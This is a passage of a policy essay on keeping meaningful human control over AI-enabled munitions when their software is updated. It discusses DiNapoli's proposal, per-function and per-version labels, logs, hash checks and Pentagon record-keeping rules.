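DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control over the use of AI in targeting. He considers control generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another.

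This proposal is looser than most earlier ones. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the ICRC and Article 36 (a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty rule) all required some ability to intervene in an attack. DiNapoli leaves out this requirement because many states already use defences that act too quickly for a person to intervene.

His idea that the roles compensate for one another is useful for weapons that change. After the link-loss update, the operator can't shape an attack while the radio is jammed, so control has to come from designers and testers. But the testers examined only the old version, so until they examine the new one, nobody has meaningful control over those attacks, whatever the munition's class. If engineers only retrain the recognition software, the operator can still refuse each target, but should watch more closely until the testers have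 examined the retrained software.

DiNapoli compares testing to raising a child. A father trusts his own four-year-old to stop at the kerb because he has taught the child to, but he may need to hold the hand of a neighbour's child. By this comparison, updated software is more like the neighbour's child.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a philosophical paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person to trigger an attack directly. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason not to attack a farmer. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

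The retrained model that mistakes ten farm vehicles for tanks, instead of two, responds less well to the reason not to attack farmers. The vendor's undisclosed update threatens the second condition, because the people who understood the old munition don't understand the new one. Learning in use can make a munition meet one condition better and the other worse. A munition that learns to recognise ambulances responds better to human reasons, but there may no longer be anyone who understands what it will do.

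Critics object that meaningful human control is too vague to test. DiNapoli replies by citing the law professor Charlie Trumbull, who notes that the law of war already contains vague standards, such as the duty to take "all feasible precautions". States clarify such terms through practice. DiNapoli also compares meaningful human control to the "reasonable person" standard in accident law.

This reply is only partly convincing. Courts made the meaning of "reasonable person" clearer by publishing decisions in many cases, but armies keep most of the facts about their weapons secret. A better answer is that testers can look for a loss of control without agreeing on how much control is enough. Before an exercise, they could ask commanders to predict what the munition will do in 20 situations. If the commanders are right in 19 with the old version but only 12 with the new one, the update has probably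 made the munition harder for them to understand. Testers could also try to abort 20 attacks at random moments and count how many they stop. Together with the planted false targets suggested earlier, these tests would make a vague standard fairly practical.

Such tests would take time and staff, and the Pentagon has had trouble with easier tasks. According to the NPR story on KJZZ, four of the ten officials the GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements didn't align with the department's Responsible AI tenets, which encourage monitoring.

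A more serious worry is that designers could claim nearly all the control. DiNapoli quotes the argument that when the C-RAM, an Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, fires in fully autonomous mode, the software engineers have really made the targeting decision. If that counted as meaningful human control, almost any well-tested weapon would qualify. The ICRC doubts that control during development can make up for little or no control during an attack. At the very least, the engineers' claim should cover only the version they tested, in conditions like those of the tests.

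### Label each function, mode or engagement

The C-RAM can also work with a person taking part in the process or supervising it, so one label for the whole gun would often be wrong. Officials could instead label each mode, or follow the advice of engineers who have long treated each function separately. Applied to the invented munition and its link-loss update, such a scheme would look like this:

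| Function | As fielded | Updated, radio working | Updated, radio jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vehicles | Software | Software | Software |
| Choosing the target | Operator | Operator | Software |
| Steering the dive | Software | Software | Software |
| Calling off the dive | Operator | Operator | Nobody |
| Category | In the loop | In the loop | Out of the loop |

The table describes the weapon much better than a single label, because it shows that the enemy can now exclude the operator by jamming the radio. But someone has to redo the table after the update and think to include a column for a jammed radio.

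Labels for individual engagements would come from logs. For each attack, the system could record its operating mode, the state of the radio link, when it proposed the target and when the operator replied. If the army found that 60 of 500 attacks went ahead without approval, it would know that "in the loop" no longer described the munition, even if nobody had read the new code. If the typical reply time fell from nine seconds to one second, the army would have a reason to check what operators were doing.

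A munition that destroys itself can't return its log, and a jammed one can't transmit it. The attacks without a human in the loop would therefore be the ones missing from the record. The ground station could instead count the munitions that proposed a target but lost contact before receiving an answer. Some may have crashed, so the count would be only an upper limit on unapproved attacks, but a sudden rise would still be a warning.

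The obvious drawback is complexity. A munition with five functions, three modes and a radio that either works or doesn't has 30 entries, too many for a crew to remember under attack. Crews also lose track of which mode a weapon is in, as the director whose order led Patriot to shoot down the F/A-18 apparently did.

Officials also can't approve an engagement before it happens, but they can approve a limit for each mode, such as "no attack without an operator's approval", and use the logs to check that the weapon stays within it. This would let them give permission in advance, even though they can establish the category only afterwards.

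### Let the class expire with the software version

Officials could also limit a class to a named software version and a set of approved uses. For example, they might class version 4.2 of the munition as semi-autonomous when it attacks military vehicles in open desert and proposes no more than 20 targets an hour to each operator. Version 4.3 would have no class until an official assigned one. Version 4.2 would also lose its class if the army used it on farmland.

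The Pentagon already does something similar with counter-drone weapons. Under the September memo, a safety review applies to a particular configuration and use. According to ExecutiveGov, officials will also issue conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. But these approvals are meant to get weapons to troops sooner, while the paperwork continues, and the memo doesn't deal with classes of human control.

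Engineers can enforce the version rule with a hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash. The launcher could compare the munition's hash with the approved one and block the launch if they differ. This check would catch both a technician's unauthorised change and an official update that nobody had classified.

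The main advantage is that an updated weapon would no longer keep its old class by default. If version 4.3 contained the link-loss update, an official would have to sign a statement that it belonged in the same class as version 4.2. The official could still get this wrong, but would have to say who approves an attack when the radio fails.

Classifying every new version would be slow if updates were frequent. If engineers released a version every 14 days and officials took 10 days to classify each one, crews could keep using the old version in the meantime, but their software would always be between 10 and 24 days old. That could be too slow when the enemy has just changed how its tanks look, for example by putting tyres on them.

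Officials facing 26 updates a year might also start signing them without reading them. A new version could instead keep the previous version's class if automated tests showed that it had the same operating states and transitions, the same search area, and error rates within agreed limits. Officials would examine only the versions that failed. The tests might not detect a change that nobody had thought to measure, but hurried officials would probably miss it too.

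A weapon that learns in use would fail the hash check the first time it updated itself. The army could turn off the learning, or apply the hash only to a runtime monitor. In the second case, officials would be classifying every behavior the monitor allows, so they would have to examine the monitor very carefully.

Changes in operators' habits are the hardest for this scheme to detect. A crew can stop examining targets while the version and the approved uses stay the same. The limit of 20 proposals an hour removes one cause of hurried approval, but boredom and too much trust in the software could also cause it. If every class expired after a year, officials would at least have to look at the crews again when nothing else had changed.

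### The records a version rule needs

The United States already requires much of the record-keeping that a version rule would need. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the instruction mentioned earlier for its rule on AI-generated changes, covers almost all Pentagon software, including software embedded in equipment, but not early research and prototypes. Although the instruction doesn't classify weapons, it requires several records that officials could use to work out whether a weapon had changed.

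| Record | Does the instruction require it? | What it could show about the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials, a list of components | Yes | Which parts an update added or replaced |
| History of where the software came from and how developers built it | Yes | Whether somebody altered it without permission |
| AI models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software | Yes | Which AI tools helped to make or check an update |
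| Performance benchmarks, monitored during operation | Yes, for AI-enabled capabilities | Whether recognition has become worse |
| Approved class and uses | No | Whether the army is using it as officials expected |
| Who or what approves an attack in each mode | No | Whether the human's part has changed |

The third record may leave out the munition's own recognition model. The words "used to generate or test software" clearly fit a coding assistant that wrote part of an update, but they fit the recognition model less well. A programme office might therefore record the assistant but not the new tank pictures used to retrain the model. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* describes a broader record, an "AI Bill of Materials" that included training data, in what appears to be an earlier draft of the instruction.

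The last two rows of the table would be fairly easy to add, since they need little more than a page for each version. Someone would also have to be responsible for filling in that page correctly. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports a rule that developers remain "fully accountable" for code they generate or modify with AI. A similar rule could make a named official accountable for the statement that a new version belongs in the old class.

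But the instruction's general approach conflicts with any rule that makes a class expire. The Department of War wants its developers to treat software as "never done" and to release working versions frequently. It also prefers to buy software through a fast procedure, the software acquisition pathway. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether that pathway can keep up with AI systems, whose data and models keep changing. A service that struggles to buy such systems quickly will not welcome another signature for every version. It may accept a signature requirement more easily if most versions can inherit their class automatically.

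### In defence of simple labels

Commanders and diplomats have good reasons to keep using simple labels, even imprecise ones. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the defence of North American airspace, told senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act in time. The senators could understand this major change in policy without reading a table of functions. DiNapoli, who quotes him, accepts that the terms are a simple way to express the human's relation to a machine.

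A simple phrase can also set a useful limit. A 2024 White House framework barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Lawyers could argue about which actions are critical, but the aim is clear. Governments that spent three years on one text in Geneva would probably never agree on 30 entries for each munition, and they wouldn't give each other the hashes of their software.

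People can read more into a label than it contains. Even specialists do this, as CSIS shows with its example of the colonel who believed that policy required a human in the decision cycle. DiNapoli thinks the terms also give false comfort, because the presence of a person suggests that someone is exercising judgement.

A label would mislead people less if it described what the weapon will do next. The operator's screen could read "fires unless stopped" instead of "human on the loop". For the invented munition, it could read "waits for approval", and after the link-loss update it could add "may attack if the radio fails". An operator could understand that without training in categories, and engineers would have to admit what the update does when they wrote the new line. Diplomats could use similar wording by asking what a weapon does if nobody acts. The answer would not show whether an operator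 has enough time or information to decide well, so armies would still need tests and logs for that.
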